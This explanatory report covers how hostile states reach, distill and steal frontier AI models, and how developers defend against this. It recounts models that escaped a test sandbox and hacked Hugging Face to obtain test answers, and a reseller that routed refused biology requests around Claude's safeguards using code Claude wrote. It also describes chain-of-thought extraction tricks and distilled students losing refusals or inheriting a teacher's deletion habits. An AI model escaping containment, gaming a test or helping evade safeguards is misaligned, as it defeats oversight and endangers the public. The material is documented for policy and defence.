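# Hostile-state misuse of frontier AI and the case for restraint among competing developers

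## What frontier AI is and why hostile states complicate caution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese companies, train these models, and customers use them to write software, do research and, increasingly, carry out long tasks unattended. The same abilities are useful to governments that spy on, sabotage or steal from other countries. People cite the threat from such governments when arguing both for and against faster development. Some say that developers in democracies must build quickly so that a hostile state does not develop the most capable models first. Others say that they must build carefully because a hostile state may use or steal whatever they build, and because hurried work makes accidents more likely.

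### How developers build and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and computer code, a fragment at a time, and has it predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. After trillions of fragments and months of computation on tens of thousands of specialised chips, the model can write fluent prose and working code and answer chemistry questions. In further training, people or other models grade its answers, and it practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

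After training, the weights are fixed, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. Training the model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but copying it costs little. One trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Most of the leading American developers therefore keep their best weights secret and sell access. A customer's request goes over the internet to servers in a data centre, where the model computes an answer, and only the answer is sent back. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, check who its customers are, keep records and close accounts. It can also run a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. These measures are called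 safeguards. Other developers, including most of the main Chinese ones, publish weights for anyone to download and alter. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and their developers have no such control over them.

An agent is an AI model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser or the means to run programs. The model issues an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This can go on for hours with little human direction. An agent can therefore try to break into a company's network itself, rather than just explain how intruders do it, and if one way in fails, it can read the error message and try another. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios in February 2025 that developers would certainly build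 powerful agents, because they are more useful, and that these would be "even more powerful in the wrong hands".

A model's uplift is how much more an actor can do with it than without it. A skilled team of government hackers may mostly gain speed, while a weak team may gain abilities it never had. Anadolu Agency reported in June 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found some of the models' cyber abilities doubling roughly every eight months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that by November, safety evaluations commonly found high-risk abilities in cyberattack, in access to dangerous knowledge and in getting round safeguards.

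### Who is ahead, and who counts as hostile

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. In late 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The size of the gap is disputed, partly because the leading American developers have stronger models that they have not released. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff writes that the United States repeatedly appears to pull ahead and China quickly catches up, but he does not estimate the gap.

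In this debate, a hostile state is a government that a developer or its home government treats as an adversary. The older label is "rogue state". American officials used it in the 1990s for smaller countries, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which they accused of sponsoring terrorism and seeking weapons of mass destruction. The label was later used in writing about AI. In 2018, the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* announced a report by 26 experts on the misuse of AI by "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists". The label fits China poorly, since China is the world's second-largest economy and has a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. Yet China is usually the first country Western governments have in mind, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

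These four governments have little in common as users of AI. China has its own frontier developers and many engineers, though American export rules limit its access to the best chips. Its government wants to match or overtake the United States in AI, and its intelligence services collect foreign technology on a large scale. Russia has capable hackers and is fighting a war in Ukraine, but it has no developer near the frontier, so it gains most from models that others have built. Iran has fewer resources and more regional aims. North Korea is poor and isolated, and its hackers steal money, much of it cryptocurrency, to help pay for its weapons. All four therefore raise concerns about misuse, but the fear of being overtaken is almost entirely about China.

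"Hostile" also describes a relationship, and officials in Beijing could apply the word to Washington by the same reasoning. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but objects to using them as an excuse to protect the position of American companies or intensify competition with China. The objection has some force because the developers who warn about hostile states also profit when governments treat their companies as national assets, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong.

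### Three separate dangers

Discussions of AI and hostile states often run together three things that call for different remedies.

When a state uses a model through its developer's service, its hackers open accounts, usually under false identities, and send requests like any other customer. This is a case of what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "intentional misuse", which includes cyberattacks, large-scale disinformation and work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer's safeguards still apply, so it may refuse the request, spot the pattern of misuse, or close the account and end the state's access that day.

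**A state obtains its own copy.** It might steal the weights, download an open-weight model, or use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Distillation often produces a good imitation without access to the original weights. Once the state runs the model on its own machines, no developer can monitor what it does or cut it off. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that nobody can recall open-weight models and that users can easily remove their safeguards. Rogoff thinks rogue states and terrorist groups will eventually try to make biological weapons or new toxins with such models, though his forecast doesn't address how much the models would help them.

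In a working draft on AI security policy, the internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) writes that models can misbehave and do serious harm even without an attacker, and that nobody yet knows how to remove that risk entirely. Rogoff describes a case from 2026. Researchers at OpenAI were testing how well two frontier models could hack, and had switched off many of the models' normal safeguards. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no access to the open internet. They found an unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million open models, to get the solutions to the test they were taking. The breach went unnoticed for days and apparently reached a second firm.

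Rogoff concedes that the test was unrepresentative, given the missing safeguards, and that it did no serious harm. But no hostile state was involved, and the professionals running it expected trouble and had built a barrier against it. In October, The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported that Hassabis called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots" and said that incidents could become major within a couple of years if companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems.

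A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing for the others. A better classifier hinders a spy who uses the model through an account, but is useless against a stolen copy. Securing the weights against theft does not help when a model goes wrong in its developer's own laboratory. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis similarly distinguishes the risk from the technology itself from the problem of bad actors, who range from individuals to "rogue nations". He describes giving good users access to a technology while denying it to bad ones as "a really hard conundrum".

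### The dilemma

Suppose a developer discovers in testing that its new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and write programs that exploit them. The developer could keep the model off the market, and put off training a stronger one, until it has built better safeguards and tightened its security. In the meantime, a hostile state's developers may reach the same ability and use it. Or the developer could release the model and start on its successor. That protects its lead, but the same hostile state could misuse the model through an account or steal it.

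In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, according to Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* (2026). In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said they expected comparable hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, even though developers were withholding or restricting them, CyberScoop reported. The agencies' security chiefs added that the West still held the advantage over adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Financial News' *Five Eyes Warns of AI-Armed Cyberattacks Within Months* (2026).

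If the agencies are right, holding a model back delays attackers by months at most, but those months can still be useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, pointed out in testimony that same June that an agent able to find unknown flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. If a developer gives defenders access to its model first, they have time to repair the flaws before attackers have the same tool.

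A developer can wait by withholding a finished model or by putting off training the next one. If it withholds a model, it gives up revenue but can still use the model for research and defence. If it delays training, it also gives up some of its technical lead. Pacing means doing this deliberately, slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Most of the dispute about hostile states concerns pacing, because it is the only one of these forms of caution that directly limits a developer's capabilities.

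Whether it is worth the cost depends on three quantities, and some invented numbers show how. Say the developer wants a four-month delay.

- **The size of the lead.** With a lead of ten months, the developer is still six months ahead when the delay ends. With a lead of two months, the hostile state's developers get there two months before it. The stakes rise if recursive self-improvement takes hold, meaning that developers use AI models to build their more capable successors, since a small lead could then grow into a large one.
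- **The chance of theft.** If a hostile state has one chance in three of stealing any model trained under the developer's present security, then in a third of cases carrying on does not preserve the lead at all. It saves the thief an expensive training run. Four months spent on security might then protect the lead better than four months spent on the next model.
- **The chance of an accident.** If a rushed model is much more likely to break out of a test or damage a customer's systems, that counts against speed however large or small the lead is. It counts for less if the developer's delay only means that a more careless rival builds the same thing first.

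Nobody knows the real values with any confidence, and people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions by guessing them differently.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives great weight to the lead in AI. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted at length in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he ranked China "second only to the United States" in AI and called it the country most likely to overtake. He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. But he also warned of attacks with casualties in the millions, and described AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. In another essay that June, he judged early government action to be at least a year out of step with AI's progress. For now, that leaves much of the decision about restraint to competing companies.

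In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis worries more about developers going too fast to understand what they are building. He argues that people can solve the technical risks only if they give themselves "the time and space" to do it, and that an intense commercial and geopolitical race is denying them both. The essay proposes an American standards body that would test frontier models and could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Developers that slowed down together would not have to fear losing ground to each other, but the agreement would not restrain a Chinese developer that stayed outside it, so Hassabis wants the American scheme to grow into an international one.

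Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk concluded in a June 2026 report, according to Anadolu Agency, that AI could greatly strengthen criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states unless governments and companies improve their safety measures. They saw cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate risk, because AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper, faster and available to far more people. But they judged current models still limited in biology and chemistry. They cautioned that AI agents may leave people fewer chances to step in when a system misbehaves or someone deliberately misuses it.

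The Cambridge researchers recommended rigorous testing before release, more openness about frontier systems and closer coordination between governments. They wanted safety measures to advance as quickly as capabilities. They did not see technological progress itself as the threat, and they did not ask for a halt. Their recommendations don't specify how long a developer should wait when testing takes longer than its lead will last.

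## How barred states reach and copy frontier models

For legal and security reasons, the leading American developers do not sell access to their models everywhere. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, Russia or Iran, and customers there cannot connect directly to OpenAI's API either. Many people in those countries use the models anyway, through middlemen. Some Chinese developers have used the same middlemen to copy the models' abilities into their own models. A government that does not need a particular developer's model can download a capable open-weight one.

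### From a blocked country to a working account

A developer's first barrier is a regional block on connections from certain countries. The second is registration, which can require a phone number, a foreign credit card and, for some of Anthropic's customers, a live face scan.

A reseller gets customers in barred states past a developer's identity and location checks. It keeps a stock of accounts opened under false or borrowed identities and routes each customer's request to a server in a permitted country. The server passes the request to the developer through one of those accounts and returns the answer, so the request appears to come from an ordinary customer somewhere the developer does business. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations".

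The trade is large and mostly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found sellers advertising on shopping sites and social media at as little as 10% of the official price. Chinese AI laboratories buy from this market, but it extends well beyond them to students, professors, software developers and hobbyists. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that American officials misread the market when they describe it as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories built for copying models. The Chinese government shows little interest in closing the market.

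Prices are low partly because resellers share one flat-rate subscription among many people or use up promotional credits, according to IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens*. Some resellers also cheat their customers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested three of them closely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers reached it through Google, and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 reseller connections they checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from the pattern of its answers. A state that buys from the cheapest reseller may therefore get much less help than it paid for, but its requests are also hidden among those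 of thousands of students and programmers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one such service. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not sell. The platform relayed its traffic through American servers and used a type of account that leaves no record of conversations. Its operator treated refusals as a defect in the product, and the software sent requests that Claude would not answer to another company's model.

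Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told other developers and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using new subscriptions under fresh identities. Its customers were still reaching Claude through partner companies that keep no records. The operator then changed the software to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, and added an automatic test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

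Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It said it did not assume the scientists meant harm. Still, a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own ban failed within a week. The ban delayed the operator by only a few days. The classifier was more effective because it blocked Claude's help with the most dangerous requests, but the platform got some of that help from other developers' models, which had weaker safeguards.

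### How distillation works

A state can use a model through a relay only as long as the accounts last, but distillation lets it keep some of the model's abilities permanently. Developers routinely use distillation to train a small, cheap "student" model on the outputs of their own large "teacher". An outsider distilling a competitor's model has less information to train the student on, because it usually sees only the text that the teacher returns.

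The outsider first chooses an ability, such as writing software, and prepares many tasks that require it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with the reasoning fully explained. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

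Next the outsider records the answers and, if it can, the reasoning behind them. Frontier models usually work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers tend to hide this writing or show only a summary because it is useful for training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* lists several ways of extracting it, such as asking the model to criticise somebody else's reasoning or to explain in full how it would grade an answer. These methods are hard to detect because they all have innocent uses too. Anthropic caught one laboratory trying more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

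The student's own developer has already trained it on language and general knowledge. The student is then trained to predict the teacher's recorded reasoning and answer for each task, using the same procedure as its first training but far less material of much higher quality. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at new problems, and further training reinforces whatever scored well.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small open-weight model from Meta gained from training on other models' worked reasoning. On school-level word problems, the student model scored under 1% before training and 3% after training on only questions and final answers. Training on worked reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models raised its score to between 52% and 55%. Because the starting score was so low, some of the gain probably came from learning to set out an answer at all.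 On harder competition problems, training on worked reasoning raised the score only one to five percentage points above training on answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning taught the student less than the full text but still helped, so showing only summaries slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

A distilled copy lacks most of the original model's safeguards. Classifiers, identity checks and usage records are on the developer's servers, separate from the model, and training on the model's answers does not reproduce them. The model itself is trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the outsider asks questions that the teacher will answer, so few refusals end up in the training set. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding ability while learning little or none of its teacher's safety training.

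A model trained on another model's answers can fail to learn its refusals, even when researchers try to pass them on. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make small models harder to talk into harmful replies by training them on the answers of a safer OpenAI model. Such attacks succeeded against the OpenAI model 3.1% of the time. Against one student, Qwen3-8B, they succeeded 5.7% of the time before the training and 8.3% after it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher model trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The teacher did so almost every time, but students trained on its text learned little of this behaviour, although they did inherit its broader abilities. A planted trigger is not ordinary safety training, but both produce narrow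 behaviours that appear only under particular requests, and a training set can easily miss them.

A model trained to copy another sometimes picks up its unsafe behaviors. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents learned from a teacher that tended to delete things. In one set-up, the students chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for similar agents without that teacher, though the students' rate ranged from 9% to 60% between training runs. Anyone who copies a model this way cannot be sure which behaviors they have copied, which adds a risk of accidents to the risk of misuse.

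Anthropic found in experiments that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on either subject, because general reasoning carries over between fields. If that is right, blocking dangerous topics does not stop a copier from gaining these abilities.

### The campaigns that American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, from Claude. Anthropic linked the traffic to the companies through network addresses, account data and, for Moonshot, one of the three, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match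 American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, roughly nine times February's total for all three companies.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million (May to July) |
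| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none reported | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic believes Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

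Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept copies for training. One of these DeepSeek customers was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, and was in effect using an American model without knowing it. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from outside vendors. Qian had earlier treated the sale of such records by resellers as a rumour among Chinese programmers.

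Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not on general sale. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Withholding a model prevents this kind of copying, and releasing one sooner lets imitators start sooner.

The American government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and judged that it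 happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying that Beijing ordered it.

Anthropic competes with the accused companies and favours limits on chip exports to China, so it gains if people attribute Chinese progress to copying. The number of exchanges does not show how much the student model improved. Some dates in the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also conflict. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early that year and both American models came out after the middle of it. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The claim that large-scale campaigns took place is well supported, since a company and three agencies describe the same methods and several of the same firms, but it remains uncertain how much of China's progress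 depends on these campaigns.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and said distillation is a common, neutral practice that companies everywhere use, including American ones that distil Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and of using its security agencies to protect private business, and called the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair terms. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance, and that four of the companies named did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

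The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate. But the complaint is mainly about how the companies got access. An American company that distils a Chinese open-weight model is usually using something its owner published for others to build on. The campaigns Anthropic describes relied on false identities and stolen payment cards and account credentials, which the ministry's reply did not address.

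### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model without a false identity, and the best of these models now come from China. In July 2026 a contributor to The Cipher Brief quoted David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then publicly available from OpenAI and Anthropic. His comparison did not cover any models the two companies had not released.

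Defenders of open release point to several benefits. China's Commerce Ministry says that companies around the world, including American ones, use Chinese open models to develop their own. Businesses in the United States have adopted Chinese models partly because they are cheap. People who run a model on their own machines can also keep their data private, unlike Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, whose data did not stay private. Scientists who have the weights know which model produced a result, unlike those who bought access from the resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested.

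Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them. If a developer discovers a danger a month later, it can publish a safer version, but every existing copy will still work. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic could ban the account that used Claude, but the surveillance continued because the finished system ran on models on its own premises.

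Iran and North Korea have no frontier developers to run a distillation campaign, but if a Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the result, they can use that. Anthropic warned of this in February. An American developer that controls its own releases still has no say over what a company in Hangzhou or Beijing publishes.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

Developers have several ways to keep hostile users out or limit what they get, but Clifford concluded in *Preventing AI Misuse* that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is little evidence of how well these methods work in real use, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

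Identity checks deter casual users and make it harder for banned customers to return, but determined resellers find ways around them. Qian found that each new check had created a trade in evading it, including a market in phone numbers and face scans, often obtained from poor people. The checks also shut out ordinary students and programmers in blocked countries, who have no other legal way to buy access. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that models run on, could also check their customers, but some critics consider this incompatible with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026).

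Classifiers have the best record on narrow, well-defined dangers. One researcher in a blocked country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous flu virus, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the uplift small. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up. It moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. The reseller's biology customers also went where protection was weakest, so a strict developer protects the public less if its competitors are lax.

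Classifiers do badly when a harmful request looks like a useful one. A reseller's customer had Claude draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour, and the classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Stricter settings would have caught it but would also have blocked vaccine developers. Anthropic has accepted some blocking of legitimate work with Fable, which refuses many biology questions that have both good and bad uses. A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects will also miss someone copying a model's general reasoning, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic therefore runs separate classifiers for patterns of distillation.

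Monitoring many requests together can reveal a campaign that no single request would. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists among the warning signs accounts that run day and night without a pause, or that reach their usage limit as soon as they open. But copiers spread their requests across several developers and cloud companies, so each company sees only a part, and the American agencies want the companies to share what they find. Monitoring also depends on keeping records, but some customers with confidential data pay for a service that keeps none, and the reseller platform used that kind of service to hide. In one 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, so a developer that monitors this closely will read much harmless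 work to find the few projects that matter.

Account bans are quick and easy but achieve little on their own. The reseller returned within days, and Alibaba switched to its second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against the whole group at once. A ban can also cut off a customer if the account runs on that customer's stolen credential.

The agencies also propose letting suspected copiers keep their access but giving them worse answers. A developer might limit the depth of the reasoning, vary its style or quietly switch the account to a weaker model. This could spoil a training set without alerting the copier. An honest customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, and would not know to complain. The agencies advise developers to disclose changes in a model's behaviour to safety researchers and outside evaluators, whose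 tests would otherwise measure the wrong thing.

In a trusted-user programme, the developer reserves its most sensitive abilities for people and institutions it has checked, rather than trying to spot bad users among millions. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that this was the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities, because a classifier cannot detect a scientist's intentions. Such a programme would have kept out the anonymous customers of resellers, but it would do less against a respectable institute with a hidden military purpose. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and people like them could pass an identity check honestly.

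Limiting access to approved users mainly hurts researchers who are hard to vouch for, such as those at small laboratories, in poor countries or outside any institution. They may have to use weaker models while better-known competitors use the best ones. Developers also have to decide which universities and governments to trust and keep some record of what approved users do.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, groups monitoring and access control as measures that a developer applies when it offers a model to users, so neither applies to a copy that runs elsewhere. The survey also covers the filtering of training data. If filtering keeps a model from learning a piece of dangerous knowledge, even someone with a copy of its weights can get less from it.

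## Theft of model weights and the limits of company security

A state that steals a frontier model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation it would get through distillation, and the developer cannot cut off its access by banning accounts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, describes how weights could be stolen and sorts the possible defences into five security levels. Developers, former officials and journalists now use those levels to describe how well a company guards its models.

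### What a thief gets and still needs

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The Greek news site Protothema says investment in the most powerful models of late 2026 is in the billions.

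Like someone who distills a model, the thief also avoids the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training, as people already do with open-weight models.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and engineers may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model for a small group of users does not take much computing power. An H200, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model of two terabytes needs at least 15 of them, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. Smugglers deal in far larger quantities. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston businessman pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least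 $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in a scheme that supplied China. Even North Korea could plausibly run a stolen model for a few teams of hackers, though serving millions of people or training a successor would take thousands of chips.

Developers fit the software that runs their models to their own chips and data centres, so a thief also needs good engineers to rebuild it elsewhere. China's AI companies employ many such engineers, while Iran and North Korea have far fewer.

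A stolen model also goes out of date, since the leading developers release new models every few months. The thief can steal again, or use the copy to build a better model. A copy is an ideal teacher for distillation because the thief can see its full reasoning and the developer can't cut off access. But a state that wants to train its own frontier models needs methods as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away an important technique. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting it.

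Weights are easier to guard than ideas because the files are so large. If the machines that hold a two-terabyte model can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. At a hundred times that speed, it takes under six hours. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limiting upload speeds this way. Some thought the limits extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they wouldn't stop a thief and would badly hamper legitimate work.

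### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, frontier developers and elsewhere. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribery, blackmail, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level corresponds to one of those classes and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

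Level one stops amateurs, meaning hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack at random. A company reaches it through standard practices such as regular software updates, two-factor authentication and commercial security products.

At level two, the company can stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them in transit, monitors the copies, guards its data centres and brings in outsiders to test its defences. RAND left protection against dishonest employees out of this level, although it counts them among the biggest remaining risks to a company that has reached it.

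Level three covers those employees, along with organised criminals, well-funded terrorists and industrial spies. Defenders have to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access. Few people may work with the weights, and they use software designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive actions require more than one person's approval. The company sets decoys for intruders, watches for unusual behaviour by staff and maintains two independent layers of defence.

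The attackers at level four are leading state hacking groups carrying out their standard operations, which the top countries can run more than a hundred times a year. These groups have stocks of zero-days, flaws that a program's makers have not yet discovered, so the company can no longer rely on software for its most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, and confidential computing shields the weights inside a chip while the chip is working on them. The company also bans personal devices near those machines, tests the integrity of its employees, vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of defence.

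Level five is meant to defend against the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, and nobody has unsupervised access to them. Software and hardware come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. There are eight independent layers of defence. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

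RAND's experts largely agreed about levels one and two but disagreed much more about the higher ones. Some thought level three would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody has tested the scale by counting thefts at companies on each level, so a rating is a structured expert judgement about what would probably work.

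In its summary of the study, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable state more than an 80% chance. Those figures assume a target with only basic, level-one security and describe one step in a longer attack, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of China's chance of stealing a model from OpenAI.

Others have since developed level five, the top of the scale, further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for AI data centres. The requirements are meant to preserve as much of the researchers' productivity as possible.

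### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither was fully at level three and that this was "well below what you need" against China.

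Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security on which government and industry must work together. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported.

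The rating is also close to what Anthropic had already published about itself. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states armed with new zero-days, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights and hourly renewal of privileged logins. It withheld its caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

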